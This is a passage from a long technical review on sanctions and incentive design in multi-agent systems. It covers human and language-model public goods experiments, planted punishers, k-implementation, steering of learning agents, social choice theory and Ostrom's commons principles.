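Fehr and Gächter (2002) and Herrmann and colleagues (2008) found that people contributed much more when they could punish each other. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gives final-round contributions as 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. The increase would make each person 7.3 tokens better off before the cost of punishment. If a unit of punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, the gain disappears once each person uses more than about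 1.8 units per round.

Herrmann and colleagues found that in some societies, participants often punished those who contributed most. One explanation is that free-riders take revenge on the cooperators who punished them. Punishing high contributors lowers total earnings and gives people a reason to contribute less.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006) in which people could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Participants at first preferred the group without sanctions, but by the final rounds about 93% were in the group with them. Contributions averaged 18.3 out of 20 tokens, and participants punished more often than they rewarded. The ability to switch groups may have helped, because cooperators could leave free-riders behind.

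The most extensive test is by Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. They compared each version with an otherwise identical one without punishment. The experiment had two waves, and the second repeated each of its games 8 to 12 times for more precise results.

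| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Efficiency measures the group's total earnings after the cost of punishment. It is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything, with no punishments or rewards in either case. On average, people contributed more but earned less. The second wave's loss was smaller and could be due to chance.

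The effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In the second wave, it raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81 in one version of the game and lowered it from 0.72 to 0.40 in another. Communication was by far the best predictor of the outcome, and punishment worked better when players could chat. Longer games also made punishment more effective, but only if players could communicate.

Alsobay and colleagues suggest that communication lets groups agree on what they expect and coordinate their punishments. This supports Villatoro and colleagues' claim that a message makes punishment more effective, but only indirectly, because players could use the chat for anything, including planning their contributions.

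The damage done by each coin spent on punishment barely helped predict the outcome. Alsobay and colleagues caution that this may reflect a flaw in their statistical model, and players could compensate for weak punishments by buying more of them. If the finding holds, an adaptive scheme that changes only the strength of punishment may be adjusting something less important than whether agents can talk.

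People were also poor at predicting when punishment would help. Alsobay and colleagues asked 500 laypeople and 53 academics to forecast the results of the second wave, and none did better than the statistical model. The academics' average forecast was barely more accurate than assuming the same result for every game. Designers considering peer punishment should therefore test it in the intended setting rather than rely on expert judgement.

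### Language models that can choose to sanction

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without, as in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group multiplied its contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Agents in the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 away.

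The first four columns below come from the experiment. The last is a calculation of what agents would have earned from the same contributions if nobody had punished. Rewards do not affect this total because they only move tokens between agents.

| Model | Joined the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Average payoff | Payoff without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
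| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 18.7 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 12.6 | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 39.8 | 43.2 |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most, slightly more than the human average, but GPT-4o earned more because it hardly ever punished. The o1-mini and high-reasoning o3-mini agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have received if nobody had contributed or punished.

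All the models used rewards more than punishments, unlike the people in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether this reflects an understanding of deterrence. But rewards have an advantage in this game because a punishment destroys four tokens and a reward destroys none.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperated less than the others. They tested these models in early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. They also ran o1-preview and the high-reasoning version of o3-mini only once each. They report that models that joined the sanctioning group more often generally earned more, although the medium-reasoning o3-mini agents always joined and earned less than o1-preview, which joined less than half the time. The general pattern does not show that sanctions raised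 earnings, because a model inclined to cooperate may both contribute more and prefer the sanctioning group.

Two studies from 2026 make a more direct comparison by running the same game with and without punishment. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models. Punishment lowered final contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens out of 20. Three of the sizes tended to punish those who contributed more, while the largest tended to punish those who contributed less. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round, so revenge does not explain the targeting. The targeting also changed with the wording of the instructions. The software recorded any reply it could not read as a decision not to punish.

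Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 fairly small open models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. Punishment significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53% of an agent's tokens. The models that spent the most on punishment had the largest declines, and the two that never punished showed no change.

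This may be partly because there was little free-riding to correct. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but contributions rose in seven of the 11 models with complete data. Several models were already contributing nearly everything by the last round, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions further. These models are also sensitive to details that should not matter. In a separate prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

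Some evidence suggests that language-model agents cooperate more when they can avoid defectors. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2025) in which cooperation rose from 19% to 85% when agents could cut their links to defectors. The system also tracked reputations, so cutting links may not account for the whole increase.

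What agents are told affects how readily they exclude each other. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), language models vote on whether to remove members of a group that shares a limited resource. A note about due process lowered support for removing others in every model, by 7 to 57 percentage points. A designer who cannot control the agents' instructions therefore cannot predict how harshly they will treat each other.

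Ng and Shen's experiment compares costly peer punishment with other ways of protecting a market. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 traded goods over 200 rounds, and any agent could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. The researchers gradually added up to 16 disruptive agents. Mediation, in which agents can let a neutral program carry out a trade for them, was the most successful of the eight arrangements they tested. When both sides use the program, neither can cheat, so nobody has to punish cheating. Mediation is therefore closer to regimentation than to a peer sanction, and it works only for exchanges that a program can complete.

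## Influencing uncontrolled agents through controlled agents or payments

Agents that can choose whether to punish often leave the punishing to others. A designer who built some of the agents can avoid this by programming them to punish. A sponsor who controls no agents but has money can instead promise payments for certain behaviour. Both methods leave the uncontrolled agents free to act as they like.

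### Planting agents that punish

In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996) divide a system's agents into controllable ones, whose behaviour the designer sets, and uncontrollable ones. Their example is a warehouse where robots from several designers must return borrowed tools to storage. A new designer, under pressure to improve performance, programs a robot to save time by ignoring this rule. The warehouse's designer cannot change that robot, but can program some of the others to punish it.

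The punishers' programming is public and permanent. If breaking the rule would lower the new robot's payoff, a rational designer will make it comply, and the punishers never have to act. The threat then requires only the extra programming that lets the punishers detect violations and respond.

Brafman and Tennenholtz model this as a game between pairs of agents who meet at random, again and again. In one version, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for each agent:

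| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | −10 |
| Agent defects | 10 | −5 |

The rule is to cooperate, since this gives the two agents the highest total. A violator gets 10 from a partner who follows the rule. A punisher defects against violators, which limits them to −5.

The threat works only if violators would meet punishers often enough. With n agents, of which p are punishers, the condition is

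(n − 1 − p)/(n − 1) · (b + b′) − p/(n − 1) · (v + v′) < e + e′.

Each pair of letters covers the two roles in the game. The most a violator can get is b or b′ from a partner who follows the rule, and −v or −v′ from a punisher. An agent gets e or e′ when both partners follow the rule. The roles are identical in this prisoner's dilemma, so if q is the share of punishers among the agents a violator could meet, the condition becomes

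10(1 − q) − 5q < 2.

This requires q to be above 8/15, or about 53%. Among 100 possible partners, the designer needs 54 punishers.

Fewer punishers are needed if punishment is harsher or violators gain less. The required share would fall to 42% if mutual defection gave each agent −9 instead of −5, or to 22% if a lone defector gained 4 instead of 10.

The share of punishers needed also depends on the rule. Suppose the payoff for mutual cooperation were 0 instead of 2. The total would then be 0 whether both agents cooperated or only one did, so a rule could require cooperation in one role and defection in the other without lowering the total. For this rule, just over a third of possible partners must be punishers, compared with just over two-thirds for a rule that both must cooperate. Fewer are needed because the agent required to defect already gets its highest payoff, so only the other has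 a reason to disobey.

Such a lopsided rule is fair only because agents take both roles equally often. This symmetry also lets Brafman and Tennenholtz use the total payoff as the system's goal. They call adding payoffs across agents "a dangerous practice", but in their model the behaviour with the highest total also gives each agent its highest expected payoff. In the solar example, the neighbours and the broker never swap roles, so a higher total could leave one side permanently worse off.

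### Why contract markets are a poor fit

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira object that planted punishers are unrealistic in contracting, and the numbers above support their objection. To punish a company for breaking a contract, a planted agent would have to make a deal with it and then fail to honour that deal. If the payoffs resembled the prisoner's dilemma, the market's operator would have to run more than half of the companies that a violator could deal with.

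Companies also choose their trading partners, so a violator that recognised the punishers could avoid them, whereas an institution can fine a violator no matter who it trades with. Brafman and Tennenholtz also assume that violators act alone, but a group of violators could trade mostly with each other. Planted punishers make more sense where the operator already runs many of the agents, as in the warehouse.

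### Teaching an agent that learns

A threat deters only agents that anticipate it. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore also study agents that learn by trial and error. One controlled agent, the teacher, repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma with an uncontrolled agent, the student. The student gets 10 if both cooperate, −6 if both defect, 13 if only the student defects, and −13 if only the teacher defects. The teacher knows these payoffs and tries to make the student cooperate as often as possible, regardless of the teacher's own payoff.

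They tested two kinds of student. The "blind" student keeps one score for each action and updates it with the same formula as the incentivators of Centeno and colleagues. The other student also remembers what both agents did in the last round, and discounts payoffs by 10% for each round of delay.

For the blind student, Brafman and Tennenholtz calculated a nearly optimal teaching strategy. They divided the student's possible scores into about 40,000 states, and the calculation took 12 hours on a workstation of the time. The strategy worked very well when the student's choices were not too random. Two simpler methods did worse. When the teacher was also a blind learner, long-run cooperation approached 80% at best. Tit-for-tat, in which the teacher copies the student's last action, gave disappointing results.

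The student with a memory would have had about 10¹⁸ states, far too many for the same calculation. But tit-for-tat brought cooperation close to 100% when this student experimented often. When the student's experimentation faded over time, a teacher that also learned did better than tit-for-tat.

A short calculation shows why memory matters. Suppose the student and the teacher are each equally likely to cooperate or defect in the current round. Cooperating earns the student an average of −1.5 now, and defecting earns 3.5. In the next round, the teacher copies the student's earlier action, so the student averages 11.5 if it cooperated and −9.5 if it defected. Cooperating therefore earns the student 5 less now but 21 more in the next round, which is worth 18.9 after the 10% reduction. The blind student does not connect the later payoff with the earlier action, so defecting still looks better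 to it by 5.

Brafman and Tennenholtz used twice this net gain as a score to predict whether tit-for-tat would work in other games. The game above scores 27.8. Students cooperated in fewer than 20% of rounds in almost all cases where the score was below 0, and in more than 65% of rounds in most cases where it was above 8. Scores between 0 and 8 were of little use for prediction.

A teacher can also exploit a slow student. In another experiment, two agents pushed a block for 10,000 rounds, and each preferred the other to do the hard pushing. Two learners without a teacher made only 7,618 hard pushes. A teacher who always pushes gently can train the student to push hard, but the pair then makes at most 10,000 hard pushes. Brafman and Tennenholtz got many more by having the teacher push gently at first and then switch to pushing hard. The student kept pushing hard, though easing off would now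 have gained it more. This method depends on the student not noticing that its situation has changed, so it would work poorly on agents who learn quickly.

### Promises that need not be paid

In *K-Implementation* (2011, first appeared in 2004), Monderer and Tennenholtz ask how little a sponsor has to spend to bring about an outcome. They assume that the sponsor cannot change the rules, forbid actions or collect fines, and can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do. They also assume that the agents believe the promises and that the sponsor can observe their actions.

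The only other assumption about the agents is that they avoid dominated actions. One action dominates another if it is never worse, whatever the other agents do, and is sometimes better.

In one example, two customers each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. The fast one is worth $6 to a customer who has it alone, and the slow one $4. Sharing a provider halves its value. The sponsor wants the customers to use different providers. It promises customer 1 $10 if both choose the fast provider, and customer 2 $10 if both choose the slow one. The table gives customer 1's payoff first:

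| | Customer 2 chooses fast | Customer 2 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 chooses fast | $3 + $10, $3 | $6, $4 |
| Customer 1 chooses slow | $4, $6 | $2, $2 + $10 |

Customer 1 now does better with the fast provider, and customer 2 with the slow one, whatever the other does. They choose different providers, so the sponsor owes nothing.

Promises of just over $1 to customer 1 and $4 to customer 2 would have been enough. A sponsor unsure of the payoffs might promise far more to be safe, since it expects never to pay. But the model leaves out deals between the agents. With the $10 promises, the customers could agree to use the fast provider together and divide $16, instead of the $10 they get in total by using different providers. With the smaller promises, sharing a provider would give them only about $7 or $8 to divide. A sponsor therefore needs fairly accurate knowledge of the payoffs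 if the agents can collude.

The lowest cost of bringing about an outcome z is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)],

where Uᵢ is agent i's payoff, xᵢ is any action it could take, zᵢ is its part in the outcome, and z₋ᵢ is what the others do in that outcome. In other words, the sponsor has to pay each agent as much as it could gain by being the only one to deviate. The cost is zero exactly when nobody could gain in this way, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium.

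Mutual cooperation in Brafman and Tennenholtz's first prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium. Each agent could gain 8 by defecting alone, so the sponsor would have to pay 16 per round. Planted punishers could bring about the same behaviour without payments, but only if there were enough of them.

The solar coalition can be cheaper to influence. Suppose that servicing costs each household $15, and that panels always fail without it. If all three households service their panels, each earns $17.50, a profit of $2.50. But if either neighbour skips it, a household that services its panels earns $7 and loses $8, so all three might skip it. A sponsor could promise slightly more than $8 to any household that serviced its panels in a month when a neighbour did not. Each household would then do better by servicing its panels whatever its neighbours did, so all three would do it and the sponsor would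 pay nothing.

The promise could still become expensive if panels sometimes fail despite servicing. If it covered any shortfall and John's panels broke down by accident, the sponsor would owe Mary and Joseph about $8 each. If it covered only shortfalls caused by neglect, the sponsor would have to find out whether John had serviced his panels.

A sponsor that does not know the agents' private information generally cannot guarantee an outcome at zero cost. If the sponsor would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem.

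### Inferring rewards from responses to payments

A sponsor that doesn't know what an agent wants can make an offer and see how the agent responds. *Policy teaching* applies this idea to an agent that makes a series of decisions, such as a student choosing how to study or a website user deciding whether to contribute. The sponsor uses a limited budget to attach payments to the situations the agent can reach, so that the agent will follow a target policy, or plan of action.

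Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, show that if the sponsor knows the agent's rewards, it can find the cheapest suitable payments by linear programming, a standard and fast technique. If it does not know them, it proceeds as follows:

1. It observes the agent's current behaviour and rules out any rewards that would make another behaviour better for the agent.
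2. It guesses at the agent's rewards from those that remain, and works out payments that would lead to the target behaviour if the guess were right.
3. It offers the payments and observes the response.
4. If the agent adopts the target behaviour, the sponsor stops. Otherwise, the response rules out the guess and usually many other possibilities, and the sponsor guesses again.

Suppose a sponsor wants Mary to service her panels, and knows only that she gains between $0 and $80 by skipping it. She actually gains $42.50, as in the earlier case where servicing costs $60. The sponsor offers slightly more than $40, the middle of the range, and she refuses. It then offers slightly more than $60, and she accepts. The search ends there, although $43 would have been enough, because when rewards are unknown the method looks for any payment within the budget that works, not the smallest.

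The search always finds payments that work or proves that none within the budget would. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) developed the approach further in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*. They gave conditions under which the number of offers grows only with the logarithm of the range of possible rewards, as in the search for Mary's price, where each refusal halves the range. They also tested practical versions in a simulated advertising network.

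The linear program works only if the target is a specific policy. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), the sponsor instead looks for the policy that gives it the greatest value, and this problem is NP-hard. Specifying the desired behaviour can therefore make the calculation much easier than specifying a goal and searching for the behaviour that best serves it.

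The method also assumes that the agent plans perfectly, that its rewards stay the same and that it does not think about future offers. Mary might violate the last assumption by refusing $43 in the hope of getting $60. Zhang and Parkes acknowledge that a forward-looking agent may misrepresent its preferences, though they report that a simple rule can still teach such an agent if it is patient enough. *Learning to Lead* (2025) addresses this problem for agents that plan ahead and have private information by designing the interaction so that the agent has a reason to report as if it cared only about the current round.

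### Steering agents that keep learning

More recent work drops the assumption that agents plan perfectly. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that agents have "no regret", meaning that over a long period, an agent's average payoff is about as high as it could have been from always taking the same action. Many standard learning algorithms meet this condition.

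The sponsor first chooses an equilibrium. In games where each agent makes one choice per round, it then pays each agent as follows, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1:

- nothing if the agent does not play its part in the equilibrium
- a small bonus, α, if every agent plays its part
- 1 + α if the agent plays its part but another agent does not

Like the promise to the solar households, the payment of 1 protects an agent from losing out when others deviate. The bonus breaks ties, since an agent with no regret may otherwise keep choosing an equally good action.

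The bonus has to be large enough to influence the agents, but small enough for average payments to approach zero over time. Zhang, Farina and colleagues set it to

α = √(4nR(T)/T),

where n is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds and R(T) is a limit on each agent's total regret. The average payment to each agent is then at most 2α, and agents miss the chosen outcome in at most a share α of rounds. For two agents with a regret limit of √T, the formula gives:

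| Rounds | Bonus (α) | Average payment, at most | Rounds off target, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 9% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 3% |

These limits are for the worst case, and Zhang, Farina and colleagues did not try to make them as tight as possible, so agents may respond much sooner. Still, the guarantee is more useful for software that interacts thousands of times a day than for a coalition that gets paid once a month.

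The average payment can approach zero, but the total has to keep growing. If the total budget were fixed, agents could return to a worse equilibrium whenever the sponsor paid too little to change their choices, and still have no regret.

Steering is harder when a round has several moves and the sponsor sees only what happened, not what agents would have done in other circumstances. Zhang, Farina and colleagues give the example of a hunt that succeeds only if all n players join in. The sponsor can pay only in situations that are n times rarer than others if it wants to encourage a player to hunt when the others do not, without paying when everyone hunts. Each payment has to exceed n/2, so no fixed limit on payments works for every game. Steering becomes possible if the limit can rise with the number of rounds, but halving the guaranteed average payment takes 256 times as many rounds.

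### Steering without knowing the payoffs

Zhang, Farina and colleagues assume that the sponsor knows the game, including every agent's payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption.

The search for Mary's price does not work on agents that learn gradually, because earlier payments continue to affect their behaviour. An agent that has done well from past payments may also act against its interests for many rounds and still have no regret. Zhang, Chen and colleagues have the sponsor play a game against the agent, adjusting the payments to minimise the agent's total reward. This lowers the payments for actions the agent takes often, relative to those it avoids. Over time, the average payments cancel out the agent's preferences. If Mary gains $12.50 by skipping the servicing, the average payment for servicing settles $12.50 above the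 average payment for skipping it. From this difference, the sponsor learns how much she prefers to skip.

To learn about several agents, the sponsor also sends signals that let it study one agent at a time. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The number of rounds also depends on M, the number of combinations of actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

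Once the sponsor has learned the payoffs, it can steer the agents towards the outcome worth most to it after subtracting its payments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the sponsor's average result approaches the best that any sponsor could achieve, even one that knew the payoffs from the start.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, reduce the number of rounds needed to learn the payoffs. For n agents with at most m actions each, the number of rounds grows with nm³M⁵ + m²M⁴n⁴ in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method and with Mn³ in Yorulmaz and Başar's. For two agents with two actions each, M is 4 and these expressions equal 32,768 and 32. The formulas omit constant factors, so the ratio of these values is not a measured speed-up, but the gap widens as the game grows.

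Yorulmaz and Başar also extend the approach to games with several moves, where the sponsor sees only one outcome per round. The sponsor can learn the payoffs, choose the best equilibrium and steer the agents towards it in a single process. Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left this as an open problem.

Both methods for unknown payoffs require agents to have no regret under each signal separately, which is more than ordinary no-regret learning provides. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that an agent keeps a separate learning process for each signal. If the sponsor sent Mary a blue letter in some months and a red one in others, then when a red letter came, she would have to ignore everything she had learned in blue months. A designer can build software that learns this way, but an uncontrolled agent's owner has no obligation to do so, and people generally apply what they learn in one situation to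 another.

Payments greatly affect what a sponsor can learn. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a player that can influence a learner only through its own actions, not through payments, as Brafman and Tennenholtz's teacher does. The paper proves that if the player does not know the learner's payoffs, no strategy is guaranteed to steer every kind of no-regret learner. This is true even if the player has narrowed the payoffs down to two possibilities, because the learner can behave in a way that hides which is correct. The player can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates its choices. For example, if the learner has two actions, it is enough to know that it changes its behaviour only in ways that raise its payoff.

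### Agents that respond to the present

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, question whether it is realistic to assume that agents are no-regret learners. No-regret learning typically requires agents to process their whole history carefully, while people tend to rely too much on recent experience. The paper instead studies "Markovian" agents, whose next policy depends only on their current policy and rewards.

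Their main example is a stag hunt. Two players each get 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets nothing and the gatherer gets 4. A player whose partner hunts with probability p expects 5p from hunting and 4p + 2(1 − p) from gathering, so hunting is better only if p is above two-thirds. Below that, learners tend to drift towards gathering.

A temporary payment can change this. If both players hunt half the time, a bonus of just over 0.5 makes hunting the better choice. As they hunt more often, the necessary bonus shrinks, reaching zero when they hunt two-thirds of the time. Markovian agents that gradually move towards the better action would then keep hunting without payment. Agents that merely have no regret might not, which is why the sponsor in Zhang, Farina and colleagues' model can never stop paying altogether.

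In Huang, Thoma and colleagues' model, the sponsor knows the game but not exactly how the agents learn. It has a finite list of possible learning rules, one of which is correct. Before meeting the agents, it simulates every rule to find a payment strategy that does well on average across the list, weighing the final outcome against the cost. The strategy then adjusts the payments as the agents' responses reveal how they learn. The sponsor has only one chance with the real agents because it cannot reset them.

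It is hard to ensure that the list contains the correct rule. Doing so may be realistic for software that uses a few well-known algorithms, but much less so for people or for programs whose owners keep their designs secret. The sponsor may also not know how the system changes from one state to the next. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies steering under this uncertainty in models of very large populations.

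### Outcomes, payoffs and learning rules

The methods shift the burden of knowledge in different ways:

| Method | Goal | Agents' payoffs | Agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted punishers | Chosen outcome | Given | Maximise expected payoff and know about the punishers |
| Teaching a learner | Chosen action | Given | Use a known type of learning rule |
| k-implementation | Chosen outcome | Given | Avoid dominated actions |
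| Policy teaching | Chosen policy | Learned | Plan perfectly and ignore future offers |
| Steering, known payoffs | Chosen equilibrium | Given | Have no regret beyond a known limit |
| Steering, unknown payoffs | Sponsor's own objective | Learned | Have no regret under each signal |
| Steering Markovian agents | Sponsor's own objective | Given | Follow one of a known list of learning rules |

The goals in this table, like a violation target, require less agreement than a global utility function. Even a sponsor with a full objective needs to score outcomes only by its own interests. However, these methods would also work for a cartel, as would the rule of Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira.

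A sponsor that aims for the common good has to define it. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) presents a method that learns agents' preferences from their noisy responses while steering the agents towards the social optimum. With such a method, the sponsor still has to decide how to combine the preferences.

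## Is there a common measure of gain when interests conflict?

Nardin and colleagues' objection to a global utility function is strongest when one act helps some members and harms others. For example, if the broker diverts the neighbours' power to the factory, the neighbours may sue the broker, criticise it to others or switch to a competitor, while the factory may trust it more and recommend it.

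### Two reasonable ways to count

Suppose that the broker diverts 100 kWh, about a day's supply for the three households. Before any fine, the diversion changes each party's position as follows:

| | Gain or loss from the diversion |
|---|---|
| Each household | −$40 |
| Broker | +$30 |
| Factory | +$150 |

The households want the broker to keep its promise, while the broker and the factory prefer that it divert power. The regulatory agency currently fines the broker $30 for doing this, which exactly cancels the broker's gain. A slightly higher fine would stop the practice, and a slightly lower one would encourage it.

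An agency that adds up the dollars finds a net gain of $60 and lowers the fine. But a dollar probably matters more to a household than to a factory. If the agency counts each dollar the households lose as two, it finds a net loss of $60 and raises the fine.

The answer changes if a household's dollar counts for 1.5 times as much as a firm's. Choosing that weight is a political decision in which the parties have opposite interests. Better meters could correct a household's measured loss from $40 to $35, but they would not settle whether the weight should be 1.4 or 1.6.

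A vote does not avoid the choice. If everyone has one vote, the three households defeat the broker and the factory three to two, but if the coalition votes as a single party, it loses two to one. The agency could also weight votes by how much each voter stands to gain or lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) showed that this maximises total utility. Measured in dollars, the stakes are 180 for the diversion and 120 against it, so the broker would divert the power. But the agency would again be comparing a household's $40 with the factory's $150.

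Peer sanctions also give some parties more weight than others. The broker has to weigh the neighbours' criticism against the factory's praise, and it will probably listen to whoever brings it more business.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that seems to support the objection. He considered rules that turn each person's ranking of some options into one ranking for the group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, no rule for more than two options meets all of these conditions:

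- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails to produce a consistent ranking, as a third option for the broker shows. Suppose the broker could split the power equally between the households and the factory, and charge the factory the ordinary price. The factory might like this option best, because half the power covers most of its extra shift. The broker might like it least, because splitting the power would disappoint both customers and earn the broker nothing extra.

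| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Keep promise | Share | Divert |
| Broker | Divert | Keep promise | Share |
| Factory | Share | Divert | Keep promise |

If each party has one vote, keeping the promise beats sharing, sharing beats diverting, and diverting beats keeping the promise. Whatever the agency chooses, two of the three parties prefer another option.

However, the theorem concerns a rule chosen before anyone knows the members' preferences, so it does not show that a system has no global utility function. A designer who knows the preferences in one market can write a function for that market. The agency above had two such functions, each of which ranked every option consistently, and its problem was choosing between them.

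The theorem also assumes that a rule uses only rankings. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that comparing utility between people is legitimate when evaluating voting rules. An agency that accepts these comparisons can avoid the theorem's result, but it then has to defend them to the people they disadvantage.

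Different goals require different comparisons. To add up gains and losses, the agency must compare the size of one person's gain or loss with another's. To help whoever is worst off, it must compare how well off people are. To keep everyone above a minimum, it only has to know whether each person is above it.

Some preferences never arise in practice, which also limits the theorem's reach. If everyone wants as much electricity as possible, a rule need not handle households that want less. But majority votes can still cycle when everyone is selfish. Suppose three people are dividing 300 kWh. A split of 150, 150 and 0 loses to one of 0, 200 and 100, because the second and third people both gain. That second split loses to 100, 0 and 200, which in turn loses to the first.

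Cycles disappear when the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives tax rates as an example. A violation target could be another, since a member who wants a target of 10% would probably prefer 15% to 30%. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative. If the rule is to pick this favourite, nobody has a reason to lie about their own. A member who wants 30% gains nothing by asking for 90%, because the middle stays where it is.

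### Goals that require less agreement

An institution often needs much less than a ranking of every possible state. For example, the agency could rule that no customer may go without promised power for more than four hours a month. This rule wouldn't require anyone to decide how many household dollars equal one factory dollar. A day's diversion would break the limit, so the agency would raise the fine above $30. The factory might accept the limit because it also protects the factory's own supply.

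Several of the earlier schemes run on partial goals like this:

| Scheme | What people have to accept | What the goal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's fines | A tolerated share of violations | Whether obeying the norm helps anyone |
| Dell'Anna and colleagues' ring road | Limits on loop time and halted cars | How badly the road misses a limit |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' governance graph | A list of unacceptable market patterns | Harm from patterns not on the list |
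| Zhang, Farina and colleagues' steering payments | One chosen equilibrium | How good the alternatives are |

The claim that adaptive schemes need a global utility function is therefore too broad. It is true of the incentivators of Centeno and colleagues, which score states with a weighted sum.

A partial goal still favours some parties over others. The four-hour limit would let the broker cut off every household for four hours to earn the factory one dollar, but not for a fifth hour even if a hospital needed the power. When there is not enough power for everyone, every choice may break the limit, and the limit does not determine which customers to cut off. A full utility function would give an answer in each case, although people might reject it.

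The agency could also act only on changes that everyone prefers. This rule leaves many options unranked, including the original diversion. But the broker and the factory together gain $180, so they could pay each household $50, which would leave every household $10 better off and the two firms with $30 between them. A norm that allowed diversion only with full compensation would need no weights.

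This solution depends on knowing how much the households lose. They have a reason to exaggerate, and if each demanded more than $60, the firms would be better off abandoning a deal that could have helped everyone.

### Letting members write the rules

The members could instead settle such disputes by making the rules themselves. Noriega and colleagues point out that participants in a regulated system can decide on rules democratically, or elect a governor to make and enforce them.

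The best-known evidence on this comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which compares communities that shared resources such as pastures, forests and irrigation water in countries including Spain, Switzerland and Japan. Many had managed their resources without private ownership or state control. Ostrom identified eight principles that distinguished lasting arrangements from those that failed.

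Two of the principles are directly relevant to sanctions. As *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) summarises them, the first is that most people affected by the everyday rules can help change them. The second is that people who break the rules are likely to face graduated sanctions, based on the seriousness and context of the offence, from other users or from officials who answer to the users. Examples in *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) include extra labour, fines set in advance and seasonal bans on using the resource.

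The other principles are clear membership, rules that suit local conditions, accountable monitors, easy ways to resolve disputes, freedom from outside interference, and smaller institutions nested within larger ones.

Ostrom judged an institution successful if it lasted, so she did not need to calculate each community's total welfare. But a lasting institution can still treat some people badly. Her evidence also comes from comparing existing communities, which makes it hard to tell how much any one principle contributed. Households that have shared an irrigation channel for generations may find it easier to agree than strangers in an electricity market.

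### Ostrom's principles as software

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) turned six of the principles into formal rules for software agents. They left out nested institutions and, because their model has no outside authority, freedom from outside interference.

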